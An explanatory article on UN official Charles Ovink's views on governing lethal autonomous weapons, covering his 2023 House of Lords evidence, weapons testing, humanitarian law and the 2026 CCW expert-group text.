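# Charles Ovink on governing lethal autonomous weapons through the United Nations

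## Who Charles Ovink is, and how the UN deals with autonomous weapons

Charles Ovink works on political affairs for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports states' disarmament work. Ovink speaks and writes about subjects including autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN documents use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for much the same thing. States have argued at the UN for more than a decade over whether to ban these weapons, regulate them or leave them to the existing law of war. No treaty yet deals with them specifically.

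Ovink spoke about autonomous weapons most fully on 30 March 2023, in oral evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. He appeared with Vincent Boulanin, who directs work on the governance of AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Yasmin Afina, then a research associate at the London think tank Chatham House. The committee published the transcript as *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

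### Ovink's post and public record

Charles Ovink works on regional disarmament and on science and technology at UNODA, and previously worked at the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, according to the staff biography in UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*. Ovink also leads the office's work on responsible innovation in AI, according to SIPRI's *Charles Ovink*. The main part of that work was a three-year project with SIPRI, which began in early 2023 with European Union money. Its premise is that people who build AI for civilian purposes seldom know how others might use it for disinformation, cyberattacks, terrorism or military operations. Autonomous weapons are not central to Ovink's job, and this work covers them mostly as something an armed group might build from a hobby drone and civilian software.

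Boulanin ran SIPRI's side of the same project, and he and Ovink had published together the previous August. They often agreed in front of the Lords committee, but their agreement carries less weight than it would if they had no connection.

UNODA serves all the UN's member states, including those that want a ban on AWS and those that oppose one, and the states make the decisions. An official in Ovink's position can describe the debate, point to where states' views converge, and set out technical and legal risks, but cannot decide for the states what the law should be. The official can also repeat the public positions of the Secretary-General, who heads the Secretariat. Ovink opened by telling the committee "I represent the Office for Disarmament Affairs" and explaining that the office therefore looks more at the concerns than at the benefits. Later Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head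 of the British armed forces, asked why anyone should prohibit a fully autonomous system that had passed thorough testing. Ovink spoke at length about the testing, but said that on a total prohibition he would be "deferring to member states".

Since 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called LAWS politically unacceptable and morally repugnant and asked states to prohibit them, according to UNODA's account of the UN's position. Ovink repeated those words in his evidence to the Lords, where they were some of the strongest language he used, but he credited them to Guterres and they may not reflect his private opinion. Several of his published articles carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of their employers. The articles are therefore a better guide to Ovink's own views than the Lords evidence, which is more useful for understanding how UNODA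 talks about these weapons.

Ovink's public record goes back at least to a panel at the 2020 Stockholm Security Conference, which is in the reading and viewing list of UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security*. In August 2022, Ovink and Boulanin wrote about the misuse of civilian AI for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. UNODA reprinted the article as the first of a series of ten posts, which Ovink later closed with *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*. The Lords evidence came seven months after the *IEEE Spectrum* article. Ovink then wrote *AI risks for international peace and security* for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank. The essay is undated, but it discusses a statement on extinction risk from May 2023, so it is later than that.

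Ovink and Boulanin also hosted a ten-episode podcast, whose guests included people from Google DeepMind and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. UNODA publishes it with the same kind of disclaimer. On 18 October 2024, Ovink moderated a discussion of civilian AI at a side event of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In July 2025, he spoke at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, and UNODA and SIPRI published a handbook for people who teach and study AI (UNODA, *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks*, 2025). In November 2025, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink set out the project's recommendations to governments in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, written for SIPRI.

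Ovink gave evidence to the Lords in March 2023, before two UN documents on LAWS appeared. Nearly four months later, in July, Guterres published the New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief that called for a treaty on LAWS by 2026. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 on the same weapons. No later statement by Ovink on either document has come to light. The ORF essay names LAWS only in passing, and in the closing blog post Ovink mentions the intergovernmental talks on them only to observe that civilian AI falls outside their scope. The two documents are evidence about Guterres and the states that voted, and should not be used to interpret Ovink's testimony.

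### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons. SIPRI's working definition, as Boulanin gave it to the committee, covers any weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The weapon does not have to use AI. It can select targets by following fixed rules, such as "fire at any object approaching faster than this". UNODA lists land mines among weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions, because a mine, once laid, needs no further human decision to explode.

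After some discussion of definitions, Lord Grocott asked the witnesses for an example of an actual weapon, "something I can get my hands on", and Boulanin gave two kinds.

Phalanx is a gun system that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. In one mode it finds and tracks a threat, and a crew member authorises it to fire. If missiles arrive faster than people can react, the crew can switch it to an autonomous mode, in which it identifies and shoots at incoming threats without further authorisation. The human decision is then whether to switch modes. Ovink called Phalanx relatively uncontroversial because it operates at sea, where there should not be civilians. That is broadly right, though merchant ships and airliners also cross the sea. The gun's short range is probably as important a reason as its location.

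Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1990s, is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile. It targets air-defence radars. Mobile radars are hard to hit because their crews switch them on only briefly and may then move. The operator therefore sends Harpy to circle an area where radars are likely to be. When its sensor detects a radar's signal, it attacks the source. At launch, nobody knows which radar it will hit, where, or whether it will find one at all. Boulanin described this as the general characteristic of an AWS, whose user programmes in a category of target rather than a specific object at a specific place.

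Boulanin thought loitering munitions were the existing weapons closest to what people worry about, and noted research into versions that would hunt tanks. Operators could not recall the early "fire and forget" designs after launch, but later versions had a remote link and could be aborted. Boulanin took this as a sign that armed forces want to keep some control where they can. That may be right, but one type of munition is weak evidence for a general trend, and a remote link is of little use where an enemy jams communications.

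Both weapons meet SIPRI's definition, but Harpy leaves much more to chance. Phalanx in its autonomous mode guards the space around one ship during an attack that the crew knows about. Harpy spends its whole flight searching an area its operator may not be able to see. A rule that covered Harpy as an offensive weapon and exempted Phalanx as a defensive one would depend on a line that Lord Fairfax of Cameron doubted anyone could draw. Boulanin agreed that the distinction was not much use for making rules, since armed forces can also use defensive weapons to attack.

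The definition of AWS therefore affects what a ban would do and which states would accept it. A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own would outlaw ship defences that navies have relied on for decades, and few of those navies' governments would sign it. States would easily accept a ban limited to future machines beyond all human control, but it would change very little. Much of the discussion at the UN has moved towards a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some AWS and regulate the rest. This makes the definition less of an obstacle, but states still have to agree on which weapons to prohibit.

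### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how states and armed groups may fight wars, including whom and what they may attack. It applies to new weapons as it does to old ones. For AWS the rules that matter most are those on the conduct of an attack:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. Fighters who have surrendered, or whom wounds have put out of action, are off limits too.
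- Proportionality: attackers may not go ahead if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These duties fall on states and the people who act for them, so Boulanin warned the committee against speaking of weapons that "comply" with the law. The legal question about Harpy is therefore whether the commander who launches it can follow the rules, given what the commander knows at that moment.

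Distinction is easier to apply than proportionality, because a signal typical of an air-defence radar is a fairly good sign of a military objective. To judge proportionality, the commander has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing where the strike will happen. If the radar's crew has parked beside a block of flats, a sensor that only picks up radar signals won't detect the flats.

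A commander can narrow that gap with precautions, and Boulanin listed several. Designers can restrict the types of target the weapon will engage. Users can limit where and for how long it operates, for example by letting a munition loiter for ten minutes rather than three hours. Troops can issue warnings or put up fences to keep civilians away. A human can also supervise the weapon and step in, although Boulanin cautioned that supervision alone may not be enough, since people tend to trust a machine's output too readily. Which precautions a commander needs depends on the weapon and the place. A fenced perimeter in empty country requires less precaution than a town.

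A weapon should also go through a separate legal review before it reaches any commander. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon in some or all circumstances. Boulanin explained that reviewers check whether the weapon is specifically banned, as biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers are, and whether it would breach IHL's general rules. A weapon that passes usually comes with recommendations for its lawful use, which inform the rules of engagement that troops receive.

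Outsiders cannot tell how strict Article 36 reviews are, because each state examines its own weapons and no law obliges it to publish the result. Lord Browne of Ladyton asked whether anyone knew of a review that had found an autonomous system lawful. Boulanin could report no recent case, but thought Phalanx and Harpy had "most likely" been reviewed. Weapons that keep learning after they enter service would be even harder to review, because a change in behaviour could invalidate the finding that they were lawful. Boulanin expected any such learning to happen in steps, with the armed forces retesting the system between missions. Ovink said UNODA wished to explore Article 36 reviews further, and encouraged states to share good practice.

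### The two UN forums

Common rules that go further than these need agreement among states, which have sought it in two places. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including the ban on blinding lasers. In Carnegie Council's *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales*, a former UN disarmament chief recalls that Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, had warned about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report. The disarmament chief wanted to move the issue from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its First Committee, which handles disarmament, and sixteen countries there supported taking it up under the CCW. The CCW appealed because states could add a protocol on LAWS to the five it already had. But its parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Their Group of Governmental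 Experts on LAWS (GGE) has discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017.

The other forum is the General Assembly in New York, where every UN member has one vote and none has a veto. A majority can pass a resolution over the objections of the largest military powers, but resolutions are not binding. The Assembly can also vote to open negotiations on a treaty, which would bind only the states that joined. Supporters of new rules can therefore use the Assembly to get around the main military powers, which can block a text in the first forum, but those powers can then ignore the result.

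The two forums overlap in practice, and UNODA supports the work in both. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by in den Bosch, records that the Dutch ambassador who chairs the GGE briefed the Assembly's own consultations on LAWS at UNODA's invitation. The chair also spoke at a Dutch event alongside the First Committee, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Secretary-General Guterres collected governments' opinions for the Assembly in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which summarises their submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions" and keeps his own observations separate.

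## Ovink's evidence to the House of Lords and later writing

The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) numbered its questions across the whole inquiry, so the session with Ovink, Afina and Boulanin runs from Q15 to Q23. Lord Clement-Jones began by asking about the greatest benefits and most pressing concerns. Ovink said some people argue that AWS could be more accurate or cause less collateral damage, but that nobody has yet demonstrated this (Q15).

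Boulanin was more generous and listed five benefits that military planners usually cite: speed, reach, persistence, precision and the ability to coordinate large numbers of weapons. On precision, he compared AWS with unguided artillery shells. This comparison favours AWS because almost any guided weapon is more accurate than an unguided shell. Showing that autonomy itself protects civilians would require comparing an AWS with a similar weapon operated by a human, and none of the witnesses cited such a comparison.

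Ovink also worried about escalation. A state that cannot tell who sent a drone may blame the wrong country. AI that speeds up analysis can also leave leaders less time to decide, which concerned Ovink most where both sides have nuclear weapons. Boulanin pointed out that the attribution problem applies to robots in general, including remote-controlled ones, so it is a weak argument for rules specific to AWS. The argument about speed is stronger, because an AWS can fire before anyone has considered what is happening. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) imagine an AWS on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and shoots back.

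### The testing problem

Ovink repeatedly raised the issue of testing and told the committee it was not clear that anyone had a proven method for "non-deterministic" systems, meaning less predictable and more adaptable ones. The same test may give different results when repeated. The battlefield will differ from the test range, and changes in the data or algorithms may alter the weapon's behaviour after deployment (Q15).

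Variation between runs is probably the easiest of these to deal with. Artillery shells also land in slightly different places each time, and engineers handle that by firing a lot of them. Ovink did not say how many trials an AWS would need, but basic statistics gives an idea. The following calculation is an illustration and formed no part of the evidence. Suppose that a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough clean trials that a weapon with exactly that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

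0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Three thousand trials may be affordable for a cheap drone, and a simulator could run far more. But the results hold only for conditions like those tested. A clean record in open desert would help little in predicting how the weapon behaves in a foggy town, even after 3,000 more desert trials. Simulated trials have the same weakness wherever the simulator differs from the real world.

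An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed. Ovink mentioned that a few stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it, and added after the session that attackers can design inputs that look normal to people but fool a model (Q21). Lord Grocott had objected that any weapon can fail, even a bayonet. Ovink answered that a bayonet fails in a narrow range of ways, which the soldier holding it can anticipate.

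Ovink also noted that armed forces have much less training data than civilian developers, and that a model trained on one army's past operations may learn patterns peculiar to those conflicts (Q17).

### Definitions

When Lord Grocott asked for a short definition of AWS, Ovink said that a good one would be technology-neutral, so that it also covers future weapons, and would describe what a weapon does, focusing on autonomy and human control (Q19). Ovink said that states in the GGE seemed to be converging on this approach. Definitions that depend on technology become outdated. Not long ago, Ovink said, people would have accepted reliably beating a human at chess as a meaningful definition of AI.

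Ovink doubted that a treaty needs a technical definition, and pointed out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. The comparison is limited, because the states that negotiated that treaty in the 1960s had little doubt about what a nuclear weapon was. Autonomy comes in degrees, and two drones that look identical may differ only in their software.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would give up technology neutrality. They propose extra oversight for weapons that need machine learning to work and that help decide whether to use force, because those weapons can fail in ways that simpler ones do not. Their test would leave out Harpy, which they regard as predictable. This test is easier to apply than a general description of autonomy, but states might have to rewrite it when the technology changes, as Ovink's chess example suggests.

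Ovink also advised Britain that adopting a rigid definition in its own policy might later prevent it from joining a treaty.

### The exchange with Lord Houghton

Lord Houghton asked the witnesses to be positive rather than cautionary (Q20). He saw three ways to comply with IHL without new law. Governments could ban particular systems that were unlawful or that even their developers did not understand. They could limit autonomy so that a person was involved at some point in the chain. Or they could tighten existing battlefield rules, such as rules of engagement and targeting directives.

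Ovink replied that nobody had shown that an algorithm could reliably make the judgements the law requires. Houghton thought this implied that humans could never delegate to a fully autonomous system. He asked what would be unlawful about delegating to one that had passed its tests, contained no black box, and had an acceptable risk of breaching IHL, as shown by constant evaluation.

Ovink left the question of a total ban to states, but called Houghton's premise "a very big 'if'". Developers can often test civilian AI in conditions much like those it will be used in. Ovink asked what test environment could satisfy the committee that a weapon would behave the same way in war. Ovink added that even if a system were completely explainable, a human would still have to be accountable for it.

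Houghton said that a human would be responsible, because a minister would have decided that the machine could act in certain circumstances. Ovink agreed that the minister would then be legally responsible, and Houghton answered that ministers already carry that responsibility whenever they authorise lethal force. Ovink then asked how far anyone can be held responsible for behaviour that they did not understand and could not reasonably have foreseen. Houghton ended by saying that a human is probably as likely as a machine to get it wrong.

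Houghton's argument was stronger in principle, because Ovink did not name a rule that such delegation would break and accepted that someone would be responsible for it. Ovink's remaining objection was practical, and Houghton did not explain how anyone would establish that such a system was safe enough. Houghton's remark about human error suggests that an AWS should do at least as well as the people it replaces, which is a more reasonable standard than perfection. But a soldier's mistake usually affects one engagement, while a software fault may be present in every copy of a weapon.

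Afina thought it mattered most to choose situations in which the benefits of using AI outweighed the risks. Accountability was not really the issue, in Afina's view, because some human would always be accountable. Human control might be necessary in a crowded town, but in a very fast engagement human slowness could make it harder to obey the law. Afina and Ovink may both be right about accountability. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody intended it. But a court trying an individual for a war crime normally needs proof of intent or knowledge, and may find neither if the weapon did something nobody expected.

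Commanders can make surprises less likely with the precautions Boulanin listed, such as time limits and fences, without steering the weapon throughout. Boulanin said some governments dislike the phrase "meaningful human control" because others could read it as requiring continuous steering.

### Who would have to follow new rules

Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked whether a pause in AI development could work, after an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others had called for one (Q16). Ovink said that a pause, like any other international regulation, would have to be universal because almost anyone can develop or buy AI. Even an agreement among all states would achieve little unless companies, academics and civil society were involved. It would also have to restrict what armed groups could obtain. Ovink thought that such groups could probably already field a weapon that selects and attacks targets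 (Q21). States find it hard to do so lawfully, but an armed group may not care about the law.

This is a very demanding standard. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, yet many states that did join have destroyed their stocks. Armed groups will not sign a treaty on AWS. States can try to control who supplies them, but this is difficult when the supplies are hobby drones and free software.

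Lord Browne asked whether IHL was sufficient (Q22). Ovink replied that it already applies to AWS in full, and that the question was how to put it into practice. Ovink said there was a growing understanding that states should prohibit AWS that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the others, for example by limiting their targets and locations. Ovink left open whether the rules would take the form of a treaty. Afina was wary of calling the law insufficient, because that would imply it had gaps that others could exploit, and expected a treaty to be incredibly difficult to agree.

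Ovink asked twice what should happen if a state cannot satisfactorily assess whether a weapon complies with the law (Q20 and Q22), but nobody answered. A weapon that nobody can test properly should fail its Article 36 review if the state that wants it has to prove that it can be used lawfully, but it may pass if critics have to prove that it cannot.

### The committee's report and the government's reply

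The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It had heard many other witnesses, so any agreement with Ovink does not mean that Ovink persuaded it. The Ministry of Defence replied in February 2024 with *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*.

| Subject (paragraphs of the report) | Committee | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Definition (53–54) | Adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
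| Testing (90–91) | Testing for every scenario may be impossible; develop standards | Agreed that testing must be rigorous; promised to review existing standards |
| Accountability (188–189) | Humans cannot transfer it to machines | Agreed |
| Non-state actors (134–135) | They could build AWS from civilian technology; show how Britain will defend against them | Cited counter-drone policing and export controls |
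| International rules (204) | Agree an effective instrument swiftly | Considered IHL effective already; preferred to continue in the GGE |

The committee went further on international rules than any of the three witnesses had in March. Boulanin had recommended only that Britain keep supporting the discussion of IHL in Geneva (Q23).

Ovink had warned that a rigid definition of autonomous weapons might keep Britain out of a treaty, whereas the UK Government feared that any official definition might help to produce one, since campaigners would use it as the starting point for a ban. The government called this a threat to British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. The committee's definitions were meant to be flexible and technology-neutral, as Ovink had advised, but that did not address the government's concern.

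The government described its existing testing processes as robust and effective, and accepted that a system may need retraining and retesting if where or how it is used changes. It did not respond to the committee's suggestion that full testing might be impossible, or answer Ovink's question about what sort of test environment would be good enough.

Houghton still held this view when the Lords debated the report in April 2024. He asked the minister for an assurance that "undue caution" would not hold back progress, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

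### From autonomous weapons to civilian AI

At the end of the Lords session, Lord Fairfax asked each witness for one recommendation to the government (Q23). Ovink recommended that Britain make peace and security part of ordinary risk management in AI development, including civilian development. Ovink's model was PRINCE2, a British government project management method that others had adopted without a treaty. Ovink had explained earlier that AI engineers often work on one small part of a system and cannot easily see what others may eventually do with it (Q17).

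Civilian AI became the main subject of Ovink's later writing. Ovink wrote in the ORF essay that LAWS "do draw attention" but that people discuss the misuse of civilian technology too little. The main example is from 2022, when researchers adapted a model that predicted whether new drugs would be toxic, and it suggested 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Although someone would still have to make and deliver a chemical weapon, the researchers had started with a peaceful tool and needed little time.

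In the essay, Ovink wrote that biologists and chemists have worked with arms control experts for decades, while most AI developers have not. He also criticised the 2023 open letter and a similar statement on extinction for concentrating on hypothetical machines with human-level intelligence. By November 2025, Boulanin and colleagues, including Ovink, were more accommodating. They noted that experts disagree about which risks are likely or severe, and argued that responsible innovation would help with most of them either way. They use the term to mean that developers should look for possible harms while designing a system, and change the design or restrict access where necessary.

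Their study draws on workshops, dialogues and roundtables held between 2022 and 2025. Large AI companies, they found, now routinely take steps against misuse, though unevenly, while smaller firms told them that military misuse of their products was rarely a priority. They concluded that the industry could not solve the problem by governing itself. They recommend that:

- universities teach responsible innovation in technical courses;
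- companies let vetted outsiders test their models with the safety restrictions switched off;
- governments pay for independent testing and help small firms;
- international organisations pool testing expertise for states that have none, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI keep peace and security on its agenda.

The study points out that most of this can begin without an international agreement. That approach is more modest and more practical than the one Ovink described to the Lords, in which effective governance had to be universal, but it is not clear how much it would do about weapons. The evidence comes mainly from consultations, which are better for learning what developers think and do than for learning whether their precautions prevent harm. A careful company can refuse a suspicious customer, but it can do little about someone who has already downloaded its model.

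Governments may also want civilian technology to be converted to military use, which the study treats as a risk. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that several European countries have become less worried about this since Ukraine began defending itself with modified commercial products.

### Has testing become easier?

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most of the testing problem remains. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe AI weapons as brittle: they can fail abruptly in conditions outside their training, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. Tuning a weapon to do well in European field trials may make it perform worse elsewhere. They also found no binding standards for how states should validate such weapons.

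Results also still vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general office-type tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half. Newer models were much more accurate, judged their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules, but their consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

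Booking flights is a very different task from finding tanks, and a small image-recognition program on a drone may behave more consistently than a language model. But armed forces are beginning to use agents too. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and offer options to commanders. Afina had urged the Lords committee to consider such software as well as weapons, and cited an American program that used phone data to find al-Qaeda couriers and wrongly picked out an Al Jazeera journalist (Q22).

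Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) studied military agents more directly in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that repeated trials are independent, as in the calculation of 3,000 trials. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, and errors may be correlated, so testers can end up more confident than they should be. Another is that a system stays the same until someone changes it. An agent that remembers earlier work can change its behaviour without a new software version, so nothing prompts a retest.

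Richard and colleagues still see a use for testing. They think that, as methods mature, testers could support narrower claims: that an agent is reliable in one defined role, that its results vary within known limits, or that a separate check blocks certain actions. Some evidence would have to come from monitoring the system in service, so commanders would need to keep reconsidering whether to use it. This partly supports both sides of the exchange in Q20. Houghton spoke of delegating to a particular machine in certain circumstances, which might be defensible if those circumstances were narrow enough. Ovink's "if" would still apply to a general finding that a system is safe.

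Even good methods need people to apply them, but in May 2025 the US defense secretary ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon office that oversees the operational testing of weapons, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit agency. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that some of the remaining staff now cover kinds of warfare in which they have no expertise.

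## The expert group in Geneva and the decision of November 2026

The GGE is open to all 128 parties to the CCW, and other states can observe. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, also contributes, as do campaign groups and academics, but only the parties can make decisions.

The parties decide without voting. A text passes if no party objects when the chair puts it forward, so a party that dislikes a paragraph can hold out until the others delete it. According to the opening of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), agreement on one part is provisional until the whole is settled. A party with remaining doubts can let the text pass and put its own interpretation on record, so the parties may agree on the words but disagree about what they mean.

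Ovink told the Lords committee that UNODA gives the group "substantive support". Some of this support is administrative. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, shows that the secretariat emailed a revised draft to delegations on the chair's behalf and posted it on UNODA's meetings site. The secretariat is the Convention's Implementation Support Unit, which belongs to UNODA's Geneva branch. UNODA also does research, and lists its 2021 comparison of definitions of AWS among its resources. But it has no say in the result. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed the draft and chose what to change between versions.

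### From the first talks to a mandate without a treaty

CCW parties held informal expert meetings on LAWS in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then created the GGE at their Fifth Review Conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Review conferences happen about every five years and can set the Convention's direction. In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles. The ICRC and campaigners wanted the next review conference, in December 2021, to start treaty negotiations, but states agreed only to keep talking, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported.

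In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more specific task for 2024 to 2026, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a protocol that binds the states that join it or a political declaration that binds nobody, and the elements could be used for either. This wording postponed the biggest dispute, so that states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same draft.

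The states continued to disagree about the purpose of the draft. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026 Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript for that day.

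The uncertainty affected even the choice of verbs. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so In den Bosch deleted one paragraph. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which it said had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. "Must" remained elsewhere in the text, but Turkey took it to refer only to obligations that each state already had.

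### The session of September 2026

The group had 30 days of formal meetings over the three years, and the last five ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By Thursday most of the delegations that spoke could accept the chair's draft. South Korea said the group had already reached its destination. Switzerland called the draft the minimum needed to move forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil agreed that diluting the draft further would be untenable.

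More deletions followed anyway. The next week, at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria did not name them, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) identified Russia and the United States as among the states responsible.

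The talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date of adoption is 4 September because in den Bosch "stopped the clock" on Friday, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, put the number of countries that agreed at 128, which is the number of parties to the CCW. This means that none of them blocked the text, but they did not necessarily all support every paragraph.

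### What the agreed text covers

The text begins by describing a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari quotes this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

The description is close to what Ovink recommended in 2023. It does not mention AI or any other technology, and it focuses on what the system does and on the absence of a human. Ovink had also said, correctly, that states were converging on this approach. However, the group did not call the description a definition. In den Bosch called it a "working characterization", and Turkey noted that it does not prejudice future understandings.

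In den Bosch also put on record how to read it. A system is judged by what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The reading also distinguishes between a category of targets from which the weapon itself chooses and a particular formation chosen by the people planning the attack. Harpy is therefore a LAWS, because its operator gives it a type of radar to look for, while a munition that can only strike one column of tanks chosen by an officer probably is not. Phalanx is harder to classify because it usually shoots at missiles, which carry no crew, but if it can also shoot down a crewed aircraft on its own, the capability test would seem to include it.

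Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". The December 2025 draft had required weapons and components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would then seem not to count, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch said that the new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because modern forces increasingly connect many sensors and computers to many weapons, and the combination used may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the description could make a sensor part of a weapon because it might someday send data to one, and the sensor might then need an Article 36 review. States could fix this with a narrower phrase, but they would have to reopen a paragraph that they settled only on the last night.

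The next part of the text applies IHL to these weapons and follows the two-tier approach, at least in outline. Switzerland wanted clear prohibitions on some systems and effective regulation of the others, and on first reading it found both in Thursday's draft. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted version still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But IHL already forbids attacks with a weapon that nobody can use lawfully, so this tier adds little unless states also agree on which weapons belong in it.

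The ICRC (2026) proposed two additions that would give the tiers more content. The first would prohibit AWS designed or used to target people directly. The second would restrict all other AWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out attacking a farmhouse, even if soldiers had moved in and temporarily made it a lawful target. Harpy would comply with both rules in its usual role, but a drone that targeted individual soldiers would violate the first.

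For weapons that remain lawful, the text lists measures to reduce risk at different stages of a system's life. In den Bosch said these rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Judged against Ovink's testimony, the late changes did the most damage here. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as design and development. The kind of test Ovink asked for would measure predictability and reliability. A commander might understand a weapon's expected effects without knowing how often it fails.

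The same changes removed a reference to ethics and narrowed the scope from all of international law to IHL. Because IHL applies only in armed conflict, the text would not cover a police force that used such a weapon in peacetime.

States did keep a requirement for control and human judgement, which in den Bosch said includes an account of how people exercise them. But states interpret the requirement very differently. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. Turkey said the requirement created no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control. It also read the text as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. That is close to the delegation Lord Houghton had defended to Ovink, and Ovink's question about behaviour that nobody could reasonably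 foresee also applies to it.

Legal review also stayed in the report, but each state will carry it out under its own obligations. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stressed this and added that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Ovink had hoped that states would share good practice in these reviews, but doing so is voluntary.

The last part concerns responsibility and accountability. Armenia welcomed the references in Thursday's draft to human responsibility and a responsible chain of command. Human responsibility was probably the easiest principle to agree on, since even Houghton and Ovink had agreed that a human must answer for what the machine does. Armenia also wanted the text to address transfers of these weapons and their possible diversion, which the draft did not do. The omission matters because the armed groups that worried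 Ovink may be able to obtain an AWS even if they cannot build one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue. By then support for negotiations had grown. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour, 66 of them CCW parties. After the September session Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, but others can check their counts because they cover states that had declared a position.

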